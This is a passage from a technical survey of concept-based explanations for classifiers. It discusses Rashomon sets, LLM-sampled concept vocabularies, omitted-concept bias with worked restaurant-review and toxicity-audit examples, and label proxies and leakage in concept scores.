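| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 36 | 61 |
| Birds (CUB) | 51 | 63 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 36 | 57 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 6 | 6 |

The count for faces could not rise because that vocabulary has only six concepts. On AwA2 and CIFAR-10, label accuracy matched or exceeded that of the other methods, and concept accuracy fell slightly on CIFAR-10. One model recognised beavers mostly by what they lack, such as stripes, while another gave more weight to their chewing teeth and small size.

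All ten models use the same concept list, so the method shows how many sets of weights one vocabulary allows but does not explore other vocabularies. The diversity term rewards the models for scoring the same picture differently, but L_C rewards them for matching the same concept labels. If every model gave the correct yes-or-no answers, their scores would be identical, so the differences must come from errors or from the graded part of the scores, such as how strongly a model scores "stripes".

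Feng, Zhang and colleagues argue that the data allow many accurate ways of scoring concepts and that their method selects among them. But for pictures of bobcats and leopards, the average similarity between the models' concept scores was 0.16, compared with 0.85 for random starts, so "stripes" in one model may measure something rather different from "stripes" in another. One could train text models on annotated reviews with the same objective, and the same problem would arise.

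### Sampling vocabularies with a language model

*Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) introduces BC-LLM, a system that varies the vocabulary by drawing many short lists of concepts from a practically unlimited supply of yes-or-no questions about a text. Lists that fit the data well come up more often. A language model proposes the concepts, and BC-LLM keeps or drops them based on data that the language model has not seen.

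The language model first describes every text in short phrases. BC-LLM fits a simple model to these phrases, and the language model turns the most predictive ones into a starting list of concepts. BC-LLM then tries to replace one concept in each iteration.

1. The system drops one concept from the list and splits the notes at random into halves A and B. On half A it fits a model that uses the remaining concepts and all the phrases. The phrases with the largest weights indicate what the remaining concepts miss.
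2. The language model reads those phrases and proposes about ten replacements, each with a probability. From "chronic kidney disease" and "acute kidney injury", for example, it might propose "Does the patient have a history of kidney disease?" with a probability of 0.4.
3. The language model answers each proposed question for every note with 1 or 0, or occasionally with a probability if the note is unclear.
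4. The system compares the new list with the old one on half B and decides which to keep.

If there is only one candidate, the rule for the last step is

probability of accepting = min(1, p(labels in B | labels in A, new list) / p(labels in B | labels in A, old list))

A new list always replaces the old one if it makes the labels in B more probable, and replaces it half the time if it makes them half as probable. With ten candidates, the system first draws one, favouring those that fit B well, and the formula also accounts for the probabilities that the language model gave.

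Because BC-LLM can accept a worse list, it keeps moving between lists of similar quality, whereas a search for the single best list would discard all the others. The share of sampled lists that contain a concept indicates how well the data support that concept. These shares are rough, because in the experiments BC-LLM went through the whole list only five times and kept the last 20 lists.

Feng, Kothari and colleagues tested whether BC-LLM finds the right concepts by generating artificial labels for real hospital notes from five questions. The weights were +4 for being unemployed, +4 for being retired, +4 for alcohol use, −4 for smoking and +5 for recreational drugs. They gave BC-LLM no description of what the labels meant, allowed it room for six concepts, and trained it on 100 to 800 notes. With 400 notes it predicted as well as a model that used the five true concepts, and as the number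 of notes grew, the sampled concept lists concentrated on those five.

Smoking was a partial exception, because even with 800 notes, the lists contained many versions of the smoking question that fit the data almost equally well. Feng, Kothari and colleagues consider this desirable, since BC-LLM's results should remain uncertain when the data are insufficient to choose between concepts.

Their test for a correct concept is also lenient. A concept counts as recovered if the correlation between its scores and those of a true concept is above 0.5 in either direction. "Does the patient smoke now?" can therefore count as a match for the true question, which asks about smoking in the present or the past. The difference may hardly matter for prediction, but a doctor who wants to help people quit needs to know which question is the true one. The two explanations contradict each other about the effect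 of changing "smokes" to "stopped smoking ten years ago" in a note, because only the answer to the question about the present changes.

The second text experiment used real outcomes. A hospital's data scientists wanted to know whether doctors' notes could improve an existing model that used laboratory values and other records to predict whether heart failure patients would be readmitted. That model had an AUC of 0.60, meaning it had a 60% chance of giving a patient who was readmitted a higher risk than one who was not. Guessing would score 0.5. BC-LLM added four concepts from the notes, using 1,000 patients for training, and scored 0.64 on 500 others. Two other methods of building a bottleneck with a language model scored 0.59. The 95% confidence interval for BC-LLM's score was 0.58 to 0.70, so its improvement over the existing model could be due to chance.

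No single list dominated. A history of drug use was in 76% of the sampled lists, a complex medical history in 59%, hypertension in 47% and uncontrolled diabetes in 41%. Four clinicians rated each concept's relevance to readmission from 1 to 3, without knowing which method had produced it. BC-LLM's concepts averaged 2.5, while those of the other methods, including the original model, averaged at most 2.1. The clinicians also liked that some concepts suggested actions, such as making sure patients had follow-up appointments. Ratings like these can help people choose between lists that predict equally well, but they favour what clinicians already believe, so a surprising concept that does predict readmission might score badly.

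### When several lists are equally good

Feng, Kothari and colleagues also prove that, as the number of texts grows, the share of time BC-LLM's sampler spends on the concept lists that allow the best predictions approaches 100%. Here, the best lists are those for which a model can achieve the highest average log-likelihood. The result holds even if the language model's probabilities are unreliable.

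The proof assumes that there is a single best list, apart from the order of its concepts, and that a gap Δ separates its L from the L of any other list. The theorem therefore doesn't cover exact ties, so it doesn't show that the sampler finds every equally good vocabulary. Even a version that allowed ties would not show this if it proved only that the sampler spends all its time on the best lists, because a sampler could do that by staying on one of them forever.

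Near ties are a practical problem too, since the chance of moving from the best list to a rival is roughly e^(−nΔ) for n held-out texts. If Δ is 0.001, the sampler accepts the rival about 37% of the time with 1,000 held-out texts, but only about once in 22,000 attempts with 10,000. If two questions about smoking have different answers in only a few notes, Δ may be far smaller. If their answers are the same in every note the hospital will ever write, Δ is zero and more data can't separate them.

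The proof also requires the language model to have some minimum chance of proposing a concept that belongs on the best list. A concept the language model never proposes will not appear in any sampled list, however much data there is.

BC-LLM predicts labels in all the experiments, so the sampled lists belong to different predictors. An analyst could replace the labels with the outputs of one existing predictor, which would make the samples alternative surrogates for it. This would measure almost directly how many vocabularies fit the same predictor.

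### Choosing among good models

Rudin and colleagues think having many good models is mostly an advantage. In their experience, people are rarely satisfied with the first interpretable model they are shown, because they can see what is wrong with it. With the whole Rashomon set, they can look for an equally accurate model that also meets a fairness rule or agrees with what experts know. One interactive tool lets users browse 1,365 small decision trees for predicting reoffending. Rudin and colleagues also argue that a large Rashomon set is likely to include simple models, in which case there is no need to accept an opaque one for the sake of accuracy.

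The Rashomon slice gives some support to this view. The ten face classifiers had similar accuracy, but a common measure of unfairness between groups ranged from 0.001 to 0.059, so a developer could choose the fairest without losing accuracy. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) similarly defines a set of explanations written by language models, each of which is close to the true explanation and leads to a near-optimal model when added to that model's inputs.

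These are good reasons for people choosing a model, because each candidate's weights describe how that candidate works. They don't apply to a predictor that is already in use. A lender may prefer a surrogate that leaves out age, but that doesn't change how its predictor uses age. The 2026 definition avoids this problem by requiring closeness to the true explanation, but someone examining an unknown predictor doesn't have that explanation. Feng, Zhang and colleagues warn that a set of good models also makes cherry-picking easier. They suggest fixing the selection criteria in advance or reporting the whole slice along with the chosen model. The second option is better for surrogates, because the reader can then see which weights change from one good surrogate to the next.

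Fewer vocabularies may reach nearly equal accuracy when the target is a fixed predictor. According to Rudin and colleagues, one cause of the Rashomon effect is noise in the outcomes, such as when only one of two similar borrowers defaults. A predictor that always gives the same output for the same text has no such noise. But if its output depends on something the vocabulary lacks, two texts with identical concept scores can still get different outputs, which affects the surrogate in the same way as noise.

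### Vocabularies from repeated runs

A language model can write a different list each time it gets the same prompt, so chance determines which vocabulary the reader sees. Most of the measurements come from work on images and video. *Concepts in Motion* (2025) asked GPT-5 five times for more than 100 concepts for classifying videos of people making breakfast. The lists varied in length and content, but the resulting classifiers differed only moderately in accuracy. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) generated five vocabularies for CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, and found that they overlapped moderately in meaning but differed in wording and level of detail.

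*Unsupervised Multimodal Intent Discovery via MLLM-Guided Concept Generation and Semantic Propagation* (2026) reports greater stability. It paired the phrases from different runs with their best matches and found an average similarity of 0.91 across five seeds, where 1 means identical. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two unrelated phrases would be. Pairs that are similar but differ in meaning, such as "smokes" and "used to smoke", also raise the average.

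Stable accuracy doesn't show that the explanation is stable, since we would also expect it if many vocabularies worked about equally well. In a small text example from *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write ten yes-or-no features for sorting news articles into four topics, then revise the list repeatedly in response to errors. Accuracy on test articles was 82.7% with the first list and 81.3% with the final one, a difference well within the variation between test samples. The paper gives inconsistent accounts of how much of the first list survived, so it is unclear how different the two vocabularies were. On a harder task with seven emotions, only three of the ten original features survived, and accuracy rose from 34.7% to 41.0%.

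*Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* also tests different prompts and subsets of its adjectives, but only on its own bottleneck model. None of these studies generates several complete vocabularies for one frozen text predictor and compares the weights in the resulting surrogates. How much the explanation of a given text predictor varies from run to run is therefore still largely unmeasured.

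The nearest evidence is in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), where Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues looked for influences that language models do not mention when they explain their decisions. They kept seven models fixed and had another language model suggest concepts that might affect decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions. They then tested each concept by editing the applications, without fitting any weights. They counted a concept as an unmentioned bias if the edits shifted a model's decisions by more than chance would explain and the model cited it as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

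The measured effect can depend on how the concept is defined. In the hiring task, gender appeared as six concepts. Some versions changed the pronouns, some changed a first name from Neil to Neila, and others added words such as "male Director". Claude Sonnet 4 showed an unmentioned bias on four of the six. All four favoured women, by 2.8 to 5.1 percentage points, though some of that spread may be sampling error.

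Arcuschin and colleagues generated a separate list of concepts for each of the seven models, so a concept tested on one model might never have been tested on another. Their results table marks a concept "n.s." both when it had no significant effect on a model and when it was not on that model's list. A reader can't tell from that entry alone whether the model was tested for that bias.

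## What a missing concept does to the weights of the others

Arcuschin and colleagues could not detect a bias in a language model if the relevant concept was missing from the list for that model. When an analyst fits weights instead of editing texts, a missing concept also distorts the weights of the listed concepts. Those weights then include part of the missing concept's influence, and a short formula gives the size of that part.

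### The omitted-concept formula

An invented predictor scores restaurant reviews as 3 × food − 1 × service, where each verdict is +1 for good or −1 for bad. Good food raises the score, while good service lowers it slightly. The predictor may have learned this from reviews that praised the staff before complaining about everything else. The analyst's list of concepts includes service but not food. The food and service verdicts agree in 80 of 100 reviews.

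| Number of reviews | Food | Service | Predictor's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| 10 | +1 | −1 | 4 |
| 10 | −1 | +1 | −4 |
| 40 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

A surrogate that has only the service score fits best when it gives the average output for each score. The 50 reviews with good service have an average output of (40 × 2 − 10 × 4)/50 = 0.8, and the 50 with bad service have an average of −0.8. The surrogate's output therefore rises by 1.6 when service goes from −1 to +1, so its weight for service is +0.8, while the predictor's is −1.

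The general rule for one listed and one omitted concept is

reported weight = true weight + (true weight of the omitted concept × slope of the omitted concept on the listed one)

The slope is the average rise in the omitted score for each one-point rise in the listed score. Here the food score averages 0.6 when the service is good and −0.6 when it is bad. The food score rises by 1.2 when the service score rises by two points, so the slope is 0.6 and the reported weight is −1 + 3 × 0.6 = 0.8.

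The rule follows from the least-squares formula for the weights, w = (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀy. Let L stand for the listed concepts and O for the omitted ones, so that the predictor's outputs are y = C_L β_L + C_O β_O. An analyst who has only the listed columns gets

w = (C_LᵀC_L)⁻¹C_Lᵀ(C_L β_L + C_O β_O) = β_L + S β_O, where S = (C_LᵀC_L)⁻¹C_LᵀC_O

S contains the least-squares slopes for predicting the omitted concepts from the listed ones, each with the other listed concepts held fixed. Econometricians call the extra term Sβ_O omitted-variable bias.

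Because the slopes depend on the whole list, adding a concept can change the bias in all the other weights. If the analyst adds "the customer would return", that concept will probably take over some of food's influence, and the weight of service will move towards −1. But if two omitted concepts push the weight of service in opposite directions by similar amounts, adding only one of them increases the bias in that weight.

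If an editor changes the service from bad to good and leaves the food alone, the predictor's output falls by 2, but the surrogate predicts a rise of 1.6. In the earlier example with overall praise, updating every affected score was enough to get the right prediction. Here the analyst has already updated the only listed score, and the prediction still has the wrong sign.

Fidelity is a poor indicator of this problem. In the next table, the predictor stays the same and only the rate of agreement between the food and service verdicts varies. The last column gives the share of the variation in the predictor's outputs that the surrogate reproduces.

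| Reviews in which the verdicts agree | Slope | Reported weight of service | Variation reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −1.00 | 10% |
| 67% | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 80% | 0.60 | +0.80 | 10% |
| 97.5% | 0.95 | +1.85 | 80% |

The surrogate in the last row has by far the highest fidelity but the least accurate weight. The surrogate in the first row has exactly the right weight, but anyone who checked only its fidelity would think it had failed.

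### When an omission does no harm

The bias is zero if either factor in the product is zero. One factor is zero when the predictor ignores the omitted concept, so a list can leave out parking if remarks about parking never affect the rating. The other is zero when the omitted concept has no linear relation with the listed ones in the collection, as in the first row of the table. The weights are then correct, but the surrogate can't reproduce the part of the output that depends on the omitted concept.

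The second condition is not enough for logistic regression. For example, a predictor might compute the probability of a favourable rating as sigmoid(3 × food + 1 × service), in a collection where the two verdicts are unrelated. A logistic surrogate with only service on its list gives it a weight of 0.20 instead of 1, because food pushes most probabilities close to 0 or 1, where service can't change them much. Better service raises the probability by 10 percentage points on average, and the surrogate matches that increase with the smaller weight. The analyst can avoid this error in the weight by fitting a linear surrogate to the predictor's output before the sigmoid.

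### Confounders that are in the text

In medical research, a confounder is something that affects both the treatment and the outcome. For example, older patients may be more likely to take a drug and less likely to recover, which makes the drug look worse than it is. Researchers often can't measure every confounder.

A fixed predictor is easier to study because its output depends only on the text. The restaurant's actual quality can affect the rating only through the words of the review. In this setting, a confounder is a property of the text that affects the predictor's output and tends to occur with a listed concept in the collection of reviews. If service is listed and food is not, food can be a confounder, because well-run restaurants get both right and the two verdicts tend to agree. This correlation is a property of the collection, so the same predictor can get different weights on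 different collections. The remarks about food are in the review, so the analyst can score or edit them once someone thinks of it.

A correlation in the texts used to train the predictor can teach it to respond to a concept, whereas a correlation in the texts used for the explanation can only make it look as if the predictor responds. If both sets of texts come from the same source, the analyst can't tell from the weights of an incomplete list of concepts whether the effect is real.

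*CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) discusses a sentiment classifier for news articles. Its sample text, a commentary on a speech by Donald Trump, calls the performance "masterful" and Trump "petty" and "vindictive". Commentators tend to choose harsher adjectives for politicians they oppose, so a classifier that responds only to adjectives may give more negative outputs to articles about a particular politician. If the concept list includes politicians but no adjectives, the explanation will wrongly suggest that the classifier is politically biased.

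To estimate the effect of adjectives, Feder and colleagues make a second copy of BERT and train it to discard information about them. One part of the network learns to predict whether a masked word is an adjective, while the rest learns to make that prediction impossible. A further task trains the copy to keep information about the politician, the control concept, which it could otherwise lose along with the information about adjectives. The estimated effect is the average difference in class probabilities between a classifier built on the original BERT and one built on the copy.

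This comparison differs slightly from an edit effect because it uses two classifiers on one text instead of one classifier on two texts. Any side effect of the extra training therefore counts as an effect of adjectives. The method also needs its own list of control concepts, which the researcher chooses from a diagram of what influences what. A confounder missing from the diagram causes the same problem as food missing from the original list. Feder and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear which concepts should count as generating a text. They also find that an earlier method of erasing concepts, which has no control concepts, tends to overestimate effects.

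### Auditing a toxicity classifier

An auditor wants to know whether a toxicity classifier penalises comments for mentioning Muslims. In this invented example, 30% of the comments that mention Muslims contain an insult, compared with 10% of the others, so regressing insults on mentions gives a slope of 0.2. One candidate classifier adds 5 points for an insult and ignores mentions of Muslims, while the other adds 1 point for a mention and ignores insults.

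If the auditor's list includes mentions of Muslims but not insults, the first classifier gets a weight of 0 + 5 × 0.2 = 1 for mentions, and the second gets 1 + 0 × 0.2 = 1. The audit therefore gives the same result for the biased classifier and the unbiased one. On another website, where Muslims mostly discuss their own lives, insults might appear in 5% of the comments that mention Muslims and 10% of the rest. The first classifier's weight would then be −0.25, as if it favoured comments that mention Muslims, while the second's would still be 1.

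Adding insults to the concept list distinguishes the two classifiers on either website, and so does replacing "Muslims" with the name of another group while leaving the rest of the comment unchanged.

An omission can also hide a real bias. Suppose a classifier adds 2 points to the score of any comment in African American English, and an auditor's concept list includes informal tone but not dialect. If 40% of informal comments and 10% of formal ones are in the dialect, informal tone gets a weight of 2 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.6, even though the classifier ignores tone. The auditor would probably conclude that the classifier has a harmless preference for formal writing.

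Omitted concepts can distort the measured effect of an edit unless the edit leaves them unchanged. Such edits are harder to make for dialect than for a name, because the editor has to change many words and may also make the comment more formal. For gender and race, Feder and colleagues built a collection of texts with counterfactual versions, so researchers can compare the estimated effects on a mood classifier with the real ones.

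### Filling the gap from the predictor's own encoding

Gao and Chen designed their method, MCCE, for analysts who suspect that a concept is missing but don't know which one. They trained BERT and two newer language models, RoBERTa and Llama 3, to rate the reviews in CEBaB. They then explained each predictor with one or two of the four aspects left off the list, in every combination.

MCCE adds columns called pseudo-concepts to the scores of the listed concepts. These have no names and come from H, a table of the internal vectors with which the language model represents each review:

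C_pseudo = (I − P)H, where P = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ

P projects onto the listed concepts. Subtracting PH from H leaves only what those concepts can't reproduce. The pseudo-concepts come from this remainder, so each one is orthogonal to every listed concept. A linear surrogate then uses both the listed concepts and the pseudo-concepts as columns.

The table shows the average error in the predicted edit effects, measured by straight-line (L2) distance. The baseline is a logistic regression on the listed aspects alone.

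| Predictor | Baseline, one aspect missing | Baseline, two missing | MCCE, one missing | MCCE, two missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.10 | 1.29 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| RoBERTa | 1.15 | 1.30 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

MCCE has smaller errors throughout, and the second omission affects it less for BERT and RoBERTa. For BERT it does about as well as a method that scored 0.98 and 1.01 by learning from pairs of original and edited reviews. Gao and Chen conclude that the pseudo-concepts reduce the bias caused by the missing aspects. They don't report errors with all four aspects listed, so it is unclear how much of the baseline's 1.10 comes from the first omission.

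However, the pseudo-concepts can't have corrected the weights of the listed concepts. With β for those weights and γ for the weights of the pseudo-concepts, least squares requires

CᵀCβ + CᵀC_pseudo γ = Cᵀy

The second term is zero because the pseudo-concept columns are orthogonal to the listed concepts' columns. This leaves β = (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀy, the same as without pseudo-concepts. The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem gives the same result, since the pseudo-concepts can't reproduce any part of a listed concept.

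In the example with 100 reviews, let the encoding H contain the food score and nothing else. The pseudo-concept is then food − 0.6 × service, and the best fit is

0.8 × service + 3 × (food − 0.6 × service) = 3 × food − 1 × service

This surrogate reproduces the predictor perfectly, but the weight of service is still +0.8 because the projection removes the part of food that varies with service, which caused the bias. Using H without the projection would correct the weight in this example. With a real encoding, however, the last layer of a trained predictor may already contain the rating, which would leave nothing for service to explain.

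So where does the improvement come from? Both methods predict an edit effect by taking the surrogate's output for the new scores and subtracting the predictor's real output for the original review. The true edit effect subtracts the same number, so it cancels:

error = [surrogate(new scores) − N(x)] − [N(x′) − N(x)] = surrogate(new scores) − N(x′)

The test therefore measures how well the surrogate predicts the rating of the edited review. Anything that improves the prediction reduces the error, including information about parts of the review that the editor didn't touch.

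We can check this with the 50 invented reviews that have bad service. Changing the service to good lowers the predictor's output by 2 each time. The surrogate that uses only service has an average error of 4.08. Adding the pseudo-concept and keeping it at its original value reduces the average error by 12%, to 3.6, but this surrogate wrongly predicts a rise of 1.6 for all 50 edits.

MCCE may do better than this in practice, because its formula for a single review also uses the new scores to recompute the pseudo-concepts. In the example, recomputing food − 0.6 × service lowers the pseudo-concept by 1.2 and gives the correct total of 1.6 − 3 × 1.2 = −2. But that works because the invented encoding contains only food, and if it contained only the predictor's rating, the same procedure would predict no change.

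Some of the improvement could also come from replacing logistic regression with a linear model. A fairer test would compare MCCE with a linear baseline and subtract the surrogate's own output for the original scores. In that test, the two methods must predict identical effects if the pseudo-concepts stay fixed. MCCE's results are good evidence that the predictor's encoding helps predict ratings when aspects are missing, but weak evidence that MCCE's weights are less biased.

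### Using the label to clean the concept scores

*Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (Bahadori and Heckerman, 2020) deals with context that distorts the concept scores themselves. In one photograph of a Pelagic cormorant, reflections and the colour of the image apparently led an annotator to mark the bird's back as definitely green, a score of 1, although the average score for green backs in that species is 0.12.

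Their remedy comes from economics, where researchers use an instrument to study a cause that has a hidden confounder. An instrument is a variable that is related to the cause but not to the confounder. Bahadori and Heckerman use the label, in this case the species. They assume that each concept score c is the sum of a part that depends on the label y, a part that depends on the confounder u, and noise:

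c = f(y) + h(u) + noise

The first stage replaces each concept score with its average for the label. This average equals f(y) plus a constant, because the confounder and the noise are unrelated to the label. The second stage trains a network to predict these averages from the picture, then trains a model to predict the species from the network's output. For the cormorant, the corrected score for a green back is 0.11.

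On pictures of 200 bird species, the correction raised the share with the correct species among the model's top five guesses from 39.5% to 49.3%. In simulations, more data did not remove the bias from the ordinary scores. The correction improved the scores, but it recovered the true concepts perfectly only when the label and the confounder affected the scores in orthogonal directions.

The method assumes that the label determines the concepts, that the confounder is independent of the label, and that the confounder's influence adds to the score. These assumptions are reasonable when the label is a species and the confounder is the light on a particular day, but less so when the confounder is the background and some species usually appear among green leaves, because the background is then related to the label.

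The assumptions fail for restaurant reviews when food is missing from the list. Food is closely related to the star rating, and the diner's opinions determine the rating, while the method assumes the reverse. In CEBaB's four-star example with the rude waiter, the correction would replace the service score with the average for four-star reviews, which is probably positive, so the rudeness would disappear from the explanation. The method could still help with scoring errors unrelated to the rating.

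### What happens when the true cause is not on the list

Researchers can directly test the effect of omitting a concept if they know what a classifier relies on. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, trained 20 image classifiers to recognise five kinds of animal. In each classifier's training pictures, one animal always appeared with the same extra thing. One classifier, whose training pictures showed dogs only in snow, recognised 76% of dogs in snow and 12% of dogs without snow.

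Abid and colleagues' method explains a mistake by searching for a small set of concepts that would correct it if the picture had more or less of them. With a list of 168 concepts, the true cause was among the top three for 95% of mistakes on average. They then removed the true cause from the list and ran the method again. The table gives four of the 20 results.

| Animal | Concept removed from the list | Top five concepts without it |
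|---|---|---|
| Dog | Bed | Sofa, dog, bedclothes, muzzle, headboard |
| Dog | Snow | Mountain, car, dog, minibike, headlight |
| Bird | Sand | Water, airplane, bird, mountain, blind |
| Elephant | Building | Horse, cow, pedestal, car, bucket |

Abid and colleagues regard these concepts as hints at the missing one, which seems fair for beds. "Mountain" is a weaker hint at snow, and few people would guess "building" from the last row. A developer who doesn't know the missing concept might also take "sofa" literally, collect pictures of dogs without sofas, and leave the problem with beds unfixed.

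The cause is similar here, although the method is not least squares and so the omitted-concept formula doesn't give these rankings. Related concepts have similar directions in the network's internal representation and can partly substitute for each other. We should expect the same with text. If food is missing from the vocabulary, an explanation may well give more weight to menu variety or value for money, and these would look like plausible reasons in their own right.

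Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built a more controlled test from pictures of fictional robots called Glorps and Drents. A known rule determines each robot's type. Five features, such as a round head and antennae, each add 6 points towards Glorp, and pointy feet add 8. Knees subtract 3 points and elbows 2.

The robots' feet come in ten shapes, five pointy and five flat, but the training pictures contain only six. Annotators working from those pictures would list the six shapes as separate concepts and miss the distinction between pointy and flat. In the test, 40% of the robots had one of the other four shapes. None of the six concepts applies to these robots, so the list gives no way to tell whether their feet are pointy.

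Correcting concept scores can't help with a concept that has no score. Even after Skirzyński and colleagues corrected the scores, a bottleneck model with this list correctly classified 77% of the robots with unlisted foot shapes, compared with 92% of the rest. Replacing the six shapes with the single concept "pointy feet" raised these figures to 91% and 93%. Overall, the model with the incomplete list did slightly worse than an ordinary network without concepts, which was right 88% of the time.

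Three other designs let information from the picture reach the prediction without going through the listed concepts, but none beat the ordinary network either. In one, a simple classifier could identify the unlisted foot shapes from the internal vectors with 99% accuracy. But when Skirzyński and colleagues trained that classifier only on the shapes in the training pictures, its accuracy on the unlisted ones ranged from 30% to 90%. The vectors therefore contained information about the unlisted shapes, but a model trained on the listed shapes couldn't reliably use it.

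Elbows are also part of the rule, and neither list includes them. Because the robots come in every combination of parts, elbows are unrelated to the other features, so their influence doesn't move to any one of them. But leaving elbows out limits accuracy to about 93%, compared with 99% for a model given every feature.

A small loss of accuracy can also hide an important omission. Skirzyński and colleagues forbade a negative weight for knees, as a practitioner with a mistaken theory might, and the weight went to zero. Training accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%. But the model's automatic scores for knees were no better than chance, so they were the scores that most needed human correction. With the knee weight at zero, correcting all the concepts improved accuracy by only one or two points, compared with about eight without the constraint.

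These experiments measure accuracy and don't report how the other weights changed. They also use pictures, although the benchmark includes written descriptions of the robots, some of which omit a particular feature. The problem with the foot shapes should carry over to text, since it comes from the concept list. A complaint classifier whose list includes six billing errors would have the same difficulty with a seventh.

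Skirzyński and colleagues also tested concept lists written by a language model and scored automatically. The bottleneck model was right on 72.7% of the robots, and correcting every concept score lowered its accuracy to 64.1%. A missing concept could explain the low initial accuracy, but not why true scores made the predictions worse. They then replaced the model's graded scores with its own yes-or-no answers, without correcting any of them. On the robots affected, accuracy fell by 7.8 percentage points, the same drop as with the true answers. They concluded that the model had been relying on leakage, information in the graded scores beyond whether the named concept was present.

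## Concepts that restate the label and scores that carry it

Leakage like that in the robot experiment is hidden in the scores. A problem can also be visible in the concept list, when a concept's name means nearly the same as the label. Such a concept is called a label proxy, such as "the reviewer is dissatisfied" for a negative rating. More accurate scoring reduces leakage, but it can make a label proxy worse, because accurate scores for dissatisfaction match the rating even more closely.

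### An accurate but empty explanation

An invented predictor adds up the verdicts on four aspects of a restaurant, each scored +1 for good and −1 for bad:

output = 1.2 × food + 1 × service + 1 × ambiance + 1 × noise

All 16 combinations of verdicts are equally common in the collection. The analyst's list contains the four aspects and "the reviewer is dissatisfied", whose score is minus half the sum of the four verdicts. (Halving the sum gives this score the same standard deviation as the others, so that a penalty on large weights treats all five alike.) The output then also equals

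0.2 × food − 2 × dissatisfied

Both formulas are exact, so ordinary least squares can't distinguish between them. A sparsity penalty favours the second, because its absolute weights add up to 2.2, compared with 4.2 in the first. Dissatisfaction accounts for 91% of the second total. The table shows the surrogates obtained with and without the proxy on the list when the analyst minimises half the mean squared error plus 0.3 times the sum of the absolute weights.

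| Vocabulary | Weights | Variation reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Four aspects and "dissatisfied" | Dissatisfied −1.8, all others 0 | 97% |
| Four aspects only | Food 0.9, service, ambiance and noise 0.7 each | 92% |

The surrogate with the proxy shows the owner only that the predictor gives low ratings to unhappy customers, even though it is shorter and has higher fidelity, which makes it the better explanation by the usual standards. Quite different predictors also lead to the same surrogate weights. If food had a true weight of 0.6 and the other three aspects had 1.2 each, the analyst would still get −1.8 for dissatisfaction and 0 for everything else.

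Some real vocabularies contain concepts close to the label. Sun and colleagues' system for sorting news articles has four labels, one of which is sport, and one of its concepts is "sports events and achievements". *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compares explanations from several image systems. One system's main reason for classifying a skin lesion as melanoma was "cancer", and another listed "groom" among its reasons for "bridegroom". "Cancer" is only a partial proxy for melanoma, because basal cell carcinoma is also a label in that collection. In their own system, De Santis and colleagues tell the language model that names the concepts not to use class names, and ask again if it does. This is a sensible precaution, but the model can still use a synonym for a class name.

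### Telling a proxy from a strong concept

A quick check is to predict the output from the suspect concept alone. In the invented example, dissatisfaction alone reproduces 99% of the variation with no penalty, and food reproduces 32%. A high figure is only a reason to look closer, because if a predictor responded only to food, food alone would reproduce all the variation and be the right explanation.

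The analyst can then remove dissatisfaction from the list and refit. Without the penalty, the four aspects reproduce the output perfectly, so removing it does not lower fidelity. A sharp fall in fidelity would suggest that the proxy had been carrying information about an omitted concept. Suppose the predictor also lowers the rating for exclamation marks, and the language model that scores dissatisfaction treats them as a sign of anger. Fidelity then stays high and the vocabulary looks complete until the analyst removes the proxy.

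Concept scores also depend on what the scorer can see. Annotators who know that a review gave one star will probably mark the reviewer as dissatisfied whatever the text says, which makes the concept's agreement with the label worthless as evidence. The scorer should see neither the true label nor the predictor's output. Even then, the review text may reveal the label, for example with the words "one star is generous".

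The most informative test of whether a concept restates the label is to try to edit a text so that the concept changes and the label stays. An editor can make the food disappointing in a review that raves about the view, the staff and the music, and most readers would still expect a favourable rating. But no editor can make the writer of a one-star review satisfied and leave the review deserving one star. People, rather than the predictor, should judge whether the label still fits. A predictor that responds only to food would change its output with every edit to the food, even though "the review praises the food" doesn't restate the rating.

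Whether a concept restates the label depends on the label. Dissatisfaction restates a star rating, but it would be an informative concept for a classifier that detects fake reviews.

Summary concepts also have a reasonable defence. A predictor may work in two steps, combining remarks about the food and the service into an overall judgement and then turning that judgement into a rating, as many diners probably do. If the predictor does work this way, an explanation without the overall judgement leaves out part of the process.

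Edits can show whether the defence applies. Suppose an editor adds "I left disappointed" to a review without changing the four aspects. The invented predictor has no term for this sentence, so its output stays the same, although a surrogate built on dissatisfaction predicts a lower rating. A predictor that forms an overall judgement should lower its rating. It should also respond equally to a worse meal and a worse waiter if the two edits make the reviewer seem equally dissatisfied. Even if the predictor passes both tests, the analyst still has to explain what makes it treat a reviewer as dissatisfied, because "low rating because dissatisfied" is useful only with a further reason, such as "dissatisfied mainly because of the food".

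### How a graded score picks up the label

Leakage is harder to notice because the concept names look reasonable. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates it with four clusters of points on a plane and a single concept, roughly whether a point is in the upper half. The soft scores in the table are invented for illustration.

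| Height of the cluster's centre | Upper half? | Label | Soft score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | No | 0 | 0.02 |
| −1 | No | 1 | 0.12 |
| +1 | Yes | 0 | 0.88 |
| +2 | Yes | 1 | 0.98 |

Points in the upper half are split evenly between the two labels, and so are points in the lower half. A correct yes or no therefore doesn't help predict the label. The bottleneck model was right 49.5% of the time with hard scores and 85.6% of the time with soft scores. Soft scores help because they differ across the four clusters, so the label classifier can learn that 0.12 and 0.98 go with one label and 0.02 and 0.88 with the other.

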